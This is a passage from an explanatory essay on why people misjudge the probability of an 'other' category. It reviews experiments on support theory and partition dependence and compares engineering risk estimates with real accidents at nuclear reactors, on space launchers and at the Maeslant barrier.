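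The students who judged all five films together gave *Titanic* 56.0% and *Good Will Hunting* 14.1%. Those who judged *Titanic* first gave it 76.9%, which left only 6.7% for *Good Will Hunting*. Relative to *Titanic*, then, *Good Will Hunting* fell from 14.1/56.0 to 6.7/76.9. The second ratio is 0.35 times the first, and that is the film's weight within "not *Titanic*". *The Full Monty*, an outsider, gained far less from being judged first, rising from 7.1% to 8.4%. These are the weights of the hidden films in the two cases:

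| Hidden film | Weight when *Titanic* came first | Weight when *The Full Monty* came first |
|---|---|---|
| *As Good As It Gets* | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| *Good Will Hunting* | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| *L.A. Confidential* | 0.47 | 1.05 |
| *The Full Monty* | 0.36 | – |
| *Titanic* | – | 0.70 |

When the favourite came first, its rivals kept between a third and a half of their support, whereas all the outsider's rivals except *Titanic* kept nearly all of theirs when the outsider came first. Brenner and Koehler suggest why a strong hidden possibility might lose the most support. Someone who considers why *L.A. Confidential* might lose may recall that gritty crime films rarely win. That favours all its rivals about equally, so the person overlooks the particular appeal of *Titanic*.

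Brenner and Koehler repeated the experiment with other Oscar voters' choices, the last four teams in a college basketball championship and students' choice of major. The totals for separate judgments were always between 129% and 139%. In all six data sets, their fitted model showed heavier discounting when the possibility in the question was stronger, although a simpler comparison of the weights for college majors didn't show this pattern. The evidence that strong hidden possibilities lose more weight than weak ones is much less consistent, with a significant effect in only two of the six data sets.

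If the second pattern holds for a catch-all, a single serious cause hidden under "other" would lose more weight than a collection of minor ones. The participants in the basketball study were fans from an online discussion group. They knew the teams and could see all four names, but the probabilities they gave separately still totalled about 130%.

### When examples lower the estimate

Support theory's formula for two possibilities makes the answers total 100%, whatever the values of s(A) and s(B). But Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment* (1999), found pairs that totalled less than 100% when people had little evidence for either possibility. Perhaps someone who is asked about A notices how little evidence there is for it and doesn't consider that there is just as little for B. So although separate questions usually produce totals that are too high,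 they may produce totals that are too low when the possibilities are obscure.

Other experiments contradict the first inequality, under which adding examples to a description should never reduce its support. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski gave 162 British and American students short stories, including one about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely it was that Sarah "hates some types of pets", a second that she "hates tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third that she "hates horses or some other types of pets". All three descriptions cover the same possibilities. Across seven stories, the average rating was 56.2 out of 100 with no example and 57.3 with a fitting example like tarantulas, but only 44.6 with an unlikely one like horses.

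Another group studied a list of words that included the unlikely example, then judged the description without it. Their average was 55.0, almost the same as with no example. The estimate dropped only when horses were part of the description the students judged, which is hard to explain by memory alone.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern: typical examples made no difference, and untypical ones lowered the judged probability. The examples don't have to be absurd, since people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Sloman and colleagues propose that people think of a category in terms of a few typical members, and that examples on the page can replace those members instead of adding to them. Someone who would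 think of cancer and heart disease on reading "a disease" may think mainly of cirrhosis on reading the longer version. By the same reasoning, an untypical example with strong evidence behind it should raise the estimate, and Sloman and colleagues found that too.

People may also sometimes average the evidence for the items on a list when they should add it. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite an experiment about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious woman. People found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second must be at least as likely. They suggest that people add when they estimate frequencies or count reasons, and average when they judge by resemblance. If that is right, examples do the most harm when people have no frequencies to use and judge instead by how well a story fits.

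The variety of the examples also matters. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked Italians how likely a businessman was to visit "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month. Others read a more diverse list, "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki", before the same final phrase. Across four experiments with 1,115 people, diverse examples led to higher estimates overall, though the difference was modest, about 5 or 6 percentage points in the first three. In the one experiment that also tested a description with no examples, the average estimate for that description fell between the other two, so similar examples may have lowered estimates compared with giving none.

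Describing an event in more detail can also make it seem less likely, even when the examples are ordinary. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011, *Unpacking Unpacking*) found that this often happened, especially when people could already recall the details easily. The longer description was harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely.

Attaching numbers to the examples creates a separate problem. Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2022), told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single type of flea. A second read the names of seven types, and a third read the same names with a probability for each, such as 8%, that added up to 58%. Participants then rated how likely infection was, from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". Infection seemed less likely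 to people who saw the small individual probabilities, even though they knew the total. The names alone did not have this effect. In other experiments, a single improbable cause also produced it.

### Far-fetched examples under "other"

An AI expert who suspects that "other" gets too little probability may try to correct this by adding an example, changing the last line of a questionnaire to "other, such as an AI that steers an asteroid into the Earth". Under the original version of support theory, the example can only help, because it adds a little support to the line. Given Sloman and colleagues' evidence, it may well lower the estimate instead, because the asteroid can replace more plausible routes that the expert would otherwise have had in mind and make "other" look like a category for science fiction.

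None of these experiments tested a catch-all on a list of that kind. Participants judged one event against its opposite, so the 12-point drop in the stories about Sarah and others does not show how far "other" would fall. But it does suggest that the quality of the examples matters more than their number. Examples backed by real evidence are safer, and when several are used, they should come from different parts of the category.

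The effect of a far-fetched example also depends on how the expert uses it. If the expert judges the asteroid separately at 1% and adds this to an estimate for everything else, the total for "other" rises by one percentage point. But if the expert reads a list of such 1% entries and then judges "other" as a whole, Karmarkar and Kupor's results suggest that the estimate will be too low.

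## Partition dependence: the pull toward equal shares

According to support theory, "other" gets low probabilities because the label hides the possibilities it covers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, attribute the low probabilities to the number of categories on the list. They propose that a person judging n categories starts by giving each an equal share, 1/n, and then adjusts too little for the differences between them. They call this starting point the ignorance prior, because someone who knew nothing about the categories would give that answer. The final probabilities therefore depend on how the designer divided up the possibilities, an effect they call partition dependence.

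Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research*, connect the idea of equal shares with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats events as equally likely when nobody can tell them apart. They call the principle fallacious. The probabilities it produces depend on how the events are listed. Someone who follows it and knows nothing about six causes of a fault gives each of them 16.7%. If the list's designer merges two of the causes, the same person gives the merged cause 20%, although its two parts had received 33.3% in total.

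### A formula for the pull

Most people know something about what they are judging, so their answers fall between equal shares and what they believe:

p = λ/n + (1 − λ)p*

Here p is the probability a person reports, and p* is their underlying belief, the answer they would give if the list had no influence. The strength of the pull, λ (lambda), ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 people report what they believe, and at 1 they give every line the same number. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) starts from a model of this form in work on reducing the bias.

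Subtracting p* from both sides gives the size of the error:

p − p* = λ(1/n − p*)

The probability assigned to the catch-all is too low only if the person's underlying belief in it is greater than 1/n, and too high if that belief is smaller.

If a list has six categories and λ is 0.3, an equal share is 16.7%, so a person gives each category 0.3 × 16.7 = 5 percentage points plus 70% of the probability they believe it deserves. Someone who believes "other" deserves 40% will write 5 + 28 = 33%, 7 points below their belief, while someone who believes it deserves 5% will write 5 + 3.5 = 8.5%, 3.5 points above it.

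"Too high" here means higher than the person's own belief, because the formula describes how a list distorts a belief, not how accurate the belief was. If the person has never thought of half the ways a system can fail, the belief of 5% may be far too low, and 8.5% may be too low as well.

The same pull can make a group fail the pruning test even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose that the figures from the first illustration, from 30% for scenario A down to 10% for "other", are now people's underlying beliefs, and that λ is still 0.3:

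| | Underlying belief | Answer on six lines | Answer on three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 30% | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| Scenario B | 20% | 19.0% | 24.0% |
| Scenario C | 20% | 19.0% | removed |
| Scenario D | 12% | 13.4% | removed |
| Scenario E | 8% | 10.6% | removed |
| Other | 10% (50% without C, D and E) | 12.0% | 45.0% |

On the six-line list, C, D, E and "other" together receive 55%. On the three-line list, "other" has to cover all of them and receives 45%. The share transferred is 33/43, or 77%. People with the short list gave these possibilities 5 points too little and people with the full list gave them 5 points too much, so on this account the full list is not a neutral standard for judging the short one.

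The 10 missing points are λ multiplied by the change in equal shares. Four lines out of six have an equal share of 66.7%, and one line out of three has 33.3%. The difference is 33.3 points, and 0.3 × 33.3 = 10. An experimenter can therefore estimate λ by dividing the gap between two groups' answers by the gap between their equal shares.

### The hottest day of the week

If people start from equal shares, the wording of a question may change their answers even when it lists no options. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) tested this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* with two wordings of a question about the weather. In one version, people judged how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, so each equal share is 1/2. In the other version, people judged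 how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. This wording suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so each equal share is 1/7.

Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that University of Chicago undergraduates gave a median answer of 30% to the two-way wording and 15% to the seven-way wording. The equal shares, 1/2 and 1/7, are 35.7 points apart, so the 15-point difference between the medians implies a λ of about 0.42. Answers of exactly 1/2 were more common with the two-way wording, and answers of exactly 1/7 were more common with the seven-way wording.

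Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether wording like "the hottest day will be Sunday" makes any event sound less likely. They asked 42 people about the chance that the warmest day would fall between Monday and Friday. For this event, the equal share is larger under the seven-way wording (5/7) than under the two-way wording (1/2), so the seven-way wording should raise the estimate. The average estimate was 72% with the seven-way wording and 61% with the two-way wording.

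In another study, 73 people read an extract from a recommendation letter and estimated the chance that an applicant called K.T. would get a job at a company hiring 10 of its 100 applicants. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a choice among applicants. Finally, 144 people chose between a sure payment and a bet that General Motors would outperform the 29 other stocks in the Dow Jones index. When the wording suggested two outcomes, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% when it brought the other stocks to mind.

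Card games provide more direct evidence that people count the possibilities in front of them. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav (2004) had an experimenter deal two cards from a shuffled deck of five to each participant and keep three. The chance that the experimenter held the only ace was 3/5, and it didn't change when he looked at his hand and turned up one or two other cards, since he always had two that weren't the ace. The median answer was 3/5 when he turned up no cards, 1/2 when he turned up one and 1/3 when he turned up two. People had apparently removed the visible cards and counted what was left. In a second experiment, 66% of people answered 1/3 when he turned up two cards, but only 48% did when he pointed at the two cards instead.

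### A larger replication with smaller effects

The weekday question and the job question each had fewer than 80 participants, so chance could have had a large effect on the original results. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans recruited online. Their study was a registered report, which means reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Each participant answered every question in either the two-way or the many-way wording. Ding and Feldman updated some details, such as replacing General Motors with IBM.

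They measured the effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The table gives the many-way figures second. The implied λ is the gap between the average answers divided by the gap between the equal shares.

| Question | Equal shares | Average answers | Implied λ | d, original | d, replication |
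|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 31.9%, 26.7% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse title | 50%, 14% | 27.7%, 25.1% | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| IBM is the best stock in the Dow | 50%, 3% | 19.8%, 18.0% | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8%, 66.9% | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| K.T. gets the job | 50%, 10% | 59.9%, 47.5% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

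The original figure of 0.55 covers the first three questions combined. All five differences are in the predicted direction, but only the difference on the job question is close to its original size. The lacrosse result depends on the statistical test, and the IBM result is indistinguishable from zero.

The result for the bet did not replicate. The bet was taken by 21% of people who saw the two-way wording and 24% of those who saw the other wording, a small difference in the wrong direction. The effect size for proportions, Cohen's h, was 0.08 (95% confidence interval, −0.11 to 0.27), compared with 0.32 in the original. Some of the original participants could receive what they chose, whereas Ding and Feldman paid everyone the same.

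Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The results for weather and jobs are good evidence that the effect exists, but it is probably smaller than the original study found.

Both failures involved the stock market, and Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgments may work differently. A simpler explanation is that the wording may not have changed how people divided up the possibilities. About 41% of participants in each group gave IBM a probability within five points of 1/30. If people think of thirty companies however the question is worded, n is the same for both groups and their answers should not differ. The implied λ therefore reflects both how strongly people are drawn to equal shares and how well the wording steers them toward one set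 of categories. This could also explain why two questions about the same week's weather produced λ values of 0.15 and 0.47.

A printed list leaves less doubt about which categories people have in mind. Experiments that vary the list are therefore better evidence about questionnaires with a catch-all category.

### Fox and Clemen's five studies

Fox and Clemen varied the categories directly. In their first two studies, they found partition dependence for separate events and for numerical quantities. In the third and fourth, they found that the effect weakens as people know more about the subject. In the fifth, they found it among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that advises organisations on how to obtain such probabilities. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe three of the experiments in detail.

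In one experiment, people judged the probability that a school other than Wharton would come top in *Business Week*'s next ranking of business schools. For some of them, the description named Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford, along with any other school except Wharton. Naming the schools did not raise the estimate. But when people judged each school on a separate line, the total for schools other than Wharton was significantly higher.

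In another experiment, business students who had already studied probability and decision trees estimated where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. One list had three ranges up to 4,000 and one above it, while the other had one range up to 4,000 and three above it. Each student used one list for the NASDAQ and the other for the Jakarta index. The last digit of the student's telephone number determined which list went with which index. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students' median rating of their own knowledge was 7 for the NASDAQ and 0 for Jakarta.

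The experts, members of the Decision Analysis Society, estimated how many members the society would have in five years. For half of them, "more than 1,000" was one of five categories, while for the other half, four of the five categories were above 1,000.

| | Equal share, one line | Equal share, several lines | Median answer, one line | Median answer, several lines | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
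| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.00 |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Society with more than 1,000 members | 20% | 80% | 12% | 27% | 0.25 |

These values of λ are rough because medians don't combine as neatly as averages, but they fall in the order that Fox and Clemen's account predicts. For Jakarta, students who knew nothing gave each listed range an equal share. The experts were much less affected by the list, but the probability they gave one range still more than doubled when it was divided into four. With a λ of 0.25, both of their answers fit an underlying belief of about 9%, so even the lower answer, 12%, overstated that belief.

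Fox and Clemen conclude that the older explanations of pruning "cannot fully account" for these results. Russo and Kolzow tested three such explanations: availability, ambiguity and the idea that people take the list as a hint, which Fox and Clemen call a demand effect.

Availability doesn't explain the business school result. If people underrated the field because they had not thought of Harvard or Stanford, reading those names should have raised their estimate. Availability explains the stock price result even less well, since nobody needs a reminder that an index can close below 4,000. Ambiguity doesn't explain the results for numerical ranges either, because a society with 1,150 members fits into only one range.

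It is harder to rule out that students took the categories as a hint. A sensible student might assume that the ranges had been chosen to be about equally likely. The telephone numbers addressed this, because every student could see that a digit determined which index went with which list. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb add that people often give exactly equal answers, which makes little sense if they think the question is meant to test whether they can tell the categories apart. They also cite an experiment in which participants divided financial aid among income groups after being told that the categories were arbitrary and that 0% and 100% were acceptable answers. Families earning up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when they were split into five of the six categories and 48% when they made up only one.

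Fox, Bardolet and Lieb accept that hints may still contribute in some cases. They point out that people may also read meaning into arbitrary categories outside the laboratory. For someone who uses the answers, a mistaken inference from the list is as harmful as insufficient adjustment.

### Learning, knowledge and money

The students knew more about the NASDAQ than about the Jakarta index, but the two indices also differ in other ways. In *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006; also described by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb), See, Fox and Rottenstreich controlled what people knew. Participants watched grey or black triangles, circles, squares and diamonds flash on a screen, then estimated how often each kind had appeared. Their estimates leaned toward 1/4 for shapes and 1/2 for colours, even though they had just seen the true frequencies. When the objects appeared more slowly and more often, this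 pull was significantly weaker but did not disappear.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) suggests why knowledge should have this effect. It models people as judging probabilities from a limited number of possibilities they call to mind. If people combine these with a starting assumption that treats all options alike, their estimates move toward equal shares.

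In a simplified version, a person starts with one imaginary case for each of six causes, then recalls ten real breakdowns, five of them due to the battery. The estimate for the battery is (5 + 1) ÷ (10 + 6) = 37.5%, whereas the real cases alone would give 50%. This is the earlier formula with a λ of 6/16, or 0.375. With 100 real cases, λ falls to 6/106, or about 0.06. On this view, a pull toward equal shares is a reasonable precaution against a small sample, but it is a mistake to let whoever wrote the list decide what those shares are.

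Letting people express their uncertainty does not remove the pull. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and Segale let people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Someone who knew nothing could have avoided equal shares by giving a very wide range, but the ranges still depended on the categories.

Money and competition might reduce partition dependence. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. A trader who notices that a contract is too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up. If enough traders aren't swayed by how the outcomes are grouped, the distortion should vanish.

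Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found that partition dependence persists in markets. They ran a two-hour laboratory market and a market on NBA basketball and World Cup football that lasted several weeks. In both, dividing an event into separate contracts raised its total price. They also found signs of partition dependence in existing markets on economic statistics and horse races.

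The racing data covered 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001, according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*. Bettors overrated long shots in races with fewer horses, as the formula predicts. With a λ of 0.1, bettors would give a horse with a 2% chance of winning a 2.6% chance among twelve runners and a 3.8% chance among five. Small races may differ from large ones in other ways, so the two controlled experiments are stronger evidence. Sonnemann and colleagues concede that a specialised theory could explain any one of the four results, but argue that no rival explains all of them.

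### Findings that separate the two accounts

Many of the results described so far fit both equal shares and support theory. Both accounts predict that splitting a category raises its total, and that "other" will be too low on a short list that leaves out a lot. Both also fit the Toronto medical students' estimates for survival and death in hospital, which totalled 99%. With two possibilities, the pull toward equal shares raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other, so the total stays at 100%.

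The weekday question favours equal shares over support theory. Its two wordings name the same number of days, yet the seven-way version raised the estimate for a weekday and lowered the estimate for Sunday, in line with the fractions 5/7 and 1/7. Support theory allows wording to change an estimate, but it doesn't predict these changes. It could also account for the Jakarta result, but only after the fact, by assigning every range the same support regardless of width. The business school result counts against forgetting as an explanation but not against support theory, because the revised theory allows a list of examples to add nothing to an estimate and separate judgments to add more.

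When readers of Koehler and colleagues' murder story judged each of four suspects separately, the total of their probabilities rose as they got more evidence. A pull toward equal shares would predict a fall. Each judgment was a two-way question, guilty or not, so the pull would move every answer toward 50% and push the total above 100%. More evidence should weaken the pull and bring the total down. The rise is the enhancement effect that Koehler and colleagues' version of support theory predicts.

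The heart attack study is also hard to explain by a pull toward equal shares alone. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, and the average answer for death in hospital was 14%. An equal share of a two-way question is 50%, so even physicians who thought such a death impossible would have answered λ × 50%. The average λ was therefore at most 0.28. If it was the same for all four outcomes, the average answers should have added up to at most 128%, but they added up to 164%, with a confidence interval whose lower end was 134%.

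The same reasoning limits how much the pull toward equal shares can explain in the original car study. On the full tree of seven lines, an equal share was 14.3%, and the students gave mischief only 5.1%, so their λ was at most 0.36. The three branches that were later removed and "other" together had an equal share of 4/7 on the full tree. On the pruned tree, "other" had to cover all four with an equal share of 1/4, which is 32.1 points less. The pull could therefore have taken at most 0.36 × 32.1, or about 11.5 points, from "other". For the mechanics, who gave mischief 2.5%, the limit is 5.6 points.

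| | Students, battery tree | Students, ignition tree | Mechanics, battery tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other", if consistent | 46.8% | 61.1% | 44.1% |
| Lowest answer that equal shares can explain | 35.3% | 49.6% | 38.5% |
| "Other", actual answer | 14.0% | 22.7% | 21.5% |

These limits assume that the pull was as strong on the short trees as on the full one. A stronger pull on the short trees would not explain the gap, because it would draw "other" toward 25%, and all three groups gave it less than that. Most of the missing probability must have another cause, such as forgetting or the discounting of hidden possibilities. Fox and Clemen claim only that the pull toward equal shares explains part of the pruning effect, and the car figures are consistent with that part being fairly small.

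The two accounts differ most when the catch-all receives a small probability. Suppose someone gives 10% to "other", one of six options on a list. If the only distortion is a pull toward equal shares, with a λ of 0.3, the person's underlying belief is about 7% and the answer is too high. If the only distortion is support theory's discount, with a w of 0.5, the possibilities under "other" would have received about 18% had the list named them, and the answer is too low. An analyst who corrects for the wrong distortion will move the figure further from what the person believes.

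## How often real failures fell outside the engineers' lists

The experiments show that the probability people assign to "other" depends on the list, but they don't show how large it should have been. Accident records can help, because engineers sometimes listed possible failures years before an accident.

An accident can surprise engineers because nobody had listed its cause, or because they had listed it but given it too low a probability. Only unlisted causes belong under "other". If the engineers underrated a listed cause, raising the probability of "other" can make the error worse, because the probabilities must total 100% and some of the increase may come from that cause. Much of the evidence on engineering surprises mixes these two cases.

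### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear power plant from a list of the ways it could fail. General Electric had tried to do this for weapons reactors in the 1950s but could not arrive at realistic probabilities, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). In 1964, its staff admitted that their efforts to model failures had been unsuccessful. A team of more than 50 people spent three years drafting the 1975 study. They combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

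The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then asked seven experts to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it "conceptually impossible" to make such trees complete in a mathematical sense. They said analysts could still show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but thought the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small.

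The reviewers also considered how much the study might have missed. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, and nobody had found one in the three years since the study. Some reviewers concluded that unidentified accidents might multiply the risk by a small number, but not by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that adding up accident sequences could ever justify much confidence in a risk estimate well below the limit that operating experience had already set.

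The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results might be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, but were probably too pessimistic.

### Was Three Mile Island on the list?

Six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps in its secondary cooling system failed, and so did their backups. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant kept escaping, and the operators shut down pumps they needed.

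The study's team had found small coolant leaks to be a greater danger than most engineers thought, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak. But as Bartel notes, the team had not listed a sequence in which operators turn off the pumps because they misread a meter. It had also analysed a different reactor design. Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count Three Mile Island as a miss because the study's calculation for a loss of emergency cooling didn't allow for inadequate control room instruments.

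The disagreement is mostly about how detailed a list has to be. The engineers' list included "a small leak of coolant" but not "a small leak that the instruments hide from the operators". Labels can be broad enough to cover almost any accident or detailed enough to cover almost none, so it makes sense to judge a catch-all at the level of detail people used when they assigned the probabilities. On a questionnaire with five broad scenarios, an accident like this one would fall under "loss of coolant". The missing detail would make the estimate for that scenario too low, but it wouldn't be evidence about the estimate for "other".

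A Los Alamos analysis, *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, found WASH-1400's probability for such a release of radioactivity consistent with an accident after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the US. But one accident can't test the estimates closely. At WASH-1400's estimate for a core melt, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years was about 2%, and at five times that estimate it was about 10%.

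In the longer worldwide record, Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting in 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the study's estimate. They attribute Chernobyl to harmful actions by the operators (errors of commission), which risk analysts did not model at the time. They treat Fukushima as a known risk, although they accept that others would call it an underappreciated one. Fukushima alone would give a rate of about one in 15,000, close to the study's estimate.

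On this count, two of the three accidents came from outside the list, but three is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of actual to predicted accidents runs from about 0.8 to 12, so the study's total could have been right. Benjamin and colleagues also give a ratio of 10 for the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents. Stopping the count soon after an accident makes the rate look higher, so this figure is weaker evidence than the factor of four. The comparison is also a little unfair to the study's team, which analysed only two American reactors in detail and wasn't trying to list what could go wrong at a Soviet one.

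### How the US regulator treats missing causes

The NRC now calls this problem completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what a risk model leaves out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty about the model's numbers and about how the model represents the plant. In a 2008 notice about a draft of this guidance, the NRC said completeness uncertainty covers both phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts know about but have no agreed method for handling, so the calculated risk can omit known factors too.

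Under the guidance, analysts check whether any items they knowingly left out could matter. They can't check causes nobody has thought of, so Drouin and colleagues also call for monitoring, feedback and corrective action after a decision takes effect.

The regulator also requires protection that doesn't depend on a complete list. It finalised new rules for advanced reactors in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). One of the rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Defense in depth*, requires plants to use defence in depth to compensate for uncertainties in the safety analysis, including uncertainties in the state of knowledge. Defence in depth, as defined on the same site, means two or more independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one. Such a layer helped at Three Mile Island, where the reactor vessel held the melted fuel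 even though nobody had listed the exact sequence that melted it.

These measures reduce the harm from missing causes without estimating how likely those causes are. That makes sense for a regulator that can order another layer of protection, but it is little help to someone who has to assign a probability to "other".

### Rockets that failed more often than calculated

NASA has tried to estimate how much of a system's risk analysts overlook or underestimate. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early risk of several systems with the part that analysts knew about and understood. They call the rest "unknown and underappreciated" risks.

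The most detailed case is the Space Shuttle. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, analysts built a risk model that included the lessons of every earlier flight, and they used it to estimate the actual chance of losing the crew at each launch. Their estimate for the first flight was about 1 in 12. In 1982, a consulting firm relying on engineering judgment had put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, however, another firm that made more use of data estimated it at about 1 in 35.

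Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what engineers had learned from Columbia and from the loss of Challenger in 1986. Just before Challenger's last flight, the risk with those lessons included was about five times the risk without them. By the 87th flight, it was about three times as high. The estimates without those lessons represent a thorough analysis that nobody had carried out at the time, so the real forecasts could be much further off. Both sets of estimates would also miss any danger that had never caused an accident or a visible warning, because the model includes only what people had learned by the end.

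Most other launchers had no risk model, so Benjamin and colleagues worked from failure records. Across the launch systems they examined, 28% of each system's first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Some of that improvement came from reducing risks the engineers already knew about, and they tried to separate this part. The Atlas rocket, for example, had its first ten failures within 19 flights, a rate of 53%. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of three in the later improvement to reducing unknown and underappreciated risks, and a factor of 1.6 to reducing known ones.

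If the actual risk is K times the calculated risk, the calculation has missed a share of 1 − 1/K:

| System | Actual early risk ÷ calculated risk | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | 10 | 90% |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | 75% to 90% |
| Space Shuttle, before the loss of Challenger | 5 | 80% |
| Atlas rocket | 3 | 67% |
| Delta rocket | about 1 | about 0% |

Delta did well because its engineers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten flights in its first year. The Soviet Union developed Soyuz and Molniya in a great hurry. On this basis, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding nothing to the calculated risk of a system with at least 125 cycles of operation and a stable failure rate. For a new system built under significant time pressure, with new technology and with cost or schedule at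 least as important as safety, they suggest adding about four times the calculated risk, or up to nine times in an extreme case.

The launcher ratios are rough. Other analysts have obtained both higher and lower early failure rates from the same records, and separating known risks from surprises depends partly on judgment. For aircraft and army equipment, Benjamin and colleagues simply assume that better technology accounts for a factor of two.

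The last column includes listed causes whose probabilities were too low, so it doesn't give the right size for "other". Benjamin and colleagues put both Shuttle accidents in that group, and a larger "other" would not have corrected the estimate for either. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had succeeded and because they hadn't tested their models of the damage well enough.

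Of the three core melts and two Shuttle losses, only Chernobyl clearly had a cause outside the engineers' analysis. Three Mile Island also counts if a list had to mention misleading instruments to cover it. Five famous accidents can't establish a percentage, but they suggest that "other" should be well above zero and well below the 80% or 90% in the table.

### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier, near Rotterdam, has two floating gates that close when a storm surge threatens, protecting about two million people. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the probability that the barrier won't close when needed. An official assessment in 2022 found that outsiders couldn't verify this analysis because its assumptions, data and methods weren't clear enough.

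In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, Waasdorp (2025) looked for what the analysis had left out. He used several standard hazard-finding methods to draw up a long list, then removed items that seemed too improbable or too hard to quantify. Three remained: a group of poorly understood events, parts whose failure rates change with age, and human interventions whose reliability nobody had verified. He estimated their effects with expert judgment, fault trees that change over time, and a human reliability assessment method.

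These items could make a failure to close about ten times as likely, or up to 50% less likely. The tenfold figure doesn't measure the size of a catch-all category, because ageing parts and human interventions are mainly reasons to doubt the probabilities of things engineers already knew about. Only the poorly understood events come close to what "other" is supposed to cover.

The lower end of the range shows that an analysis can also leave out things that reduce the risk, so a bottom-up total can be too high even when its list of causes is incomplete. Lewis and colleagues made the same point about reactors. The Reactor Safety Study gave no credit for people's ability to improvise during an accident, as operators had done in 1975 when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged more than 1,600 cables.

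Waasdorp recommends keeping a register of events that earlier analyses missed. Without one, nobody can count how often such events occur, and each new analysis has to rely on someone's memory of earlier analyses.

### Estimating the chance of a new type of failure

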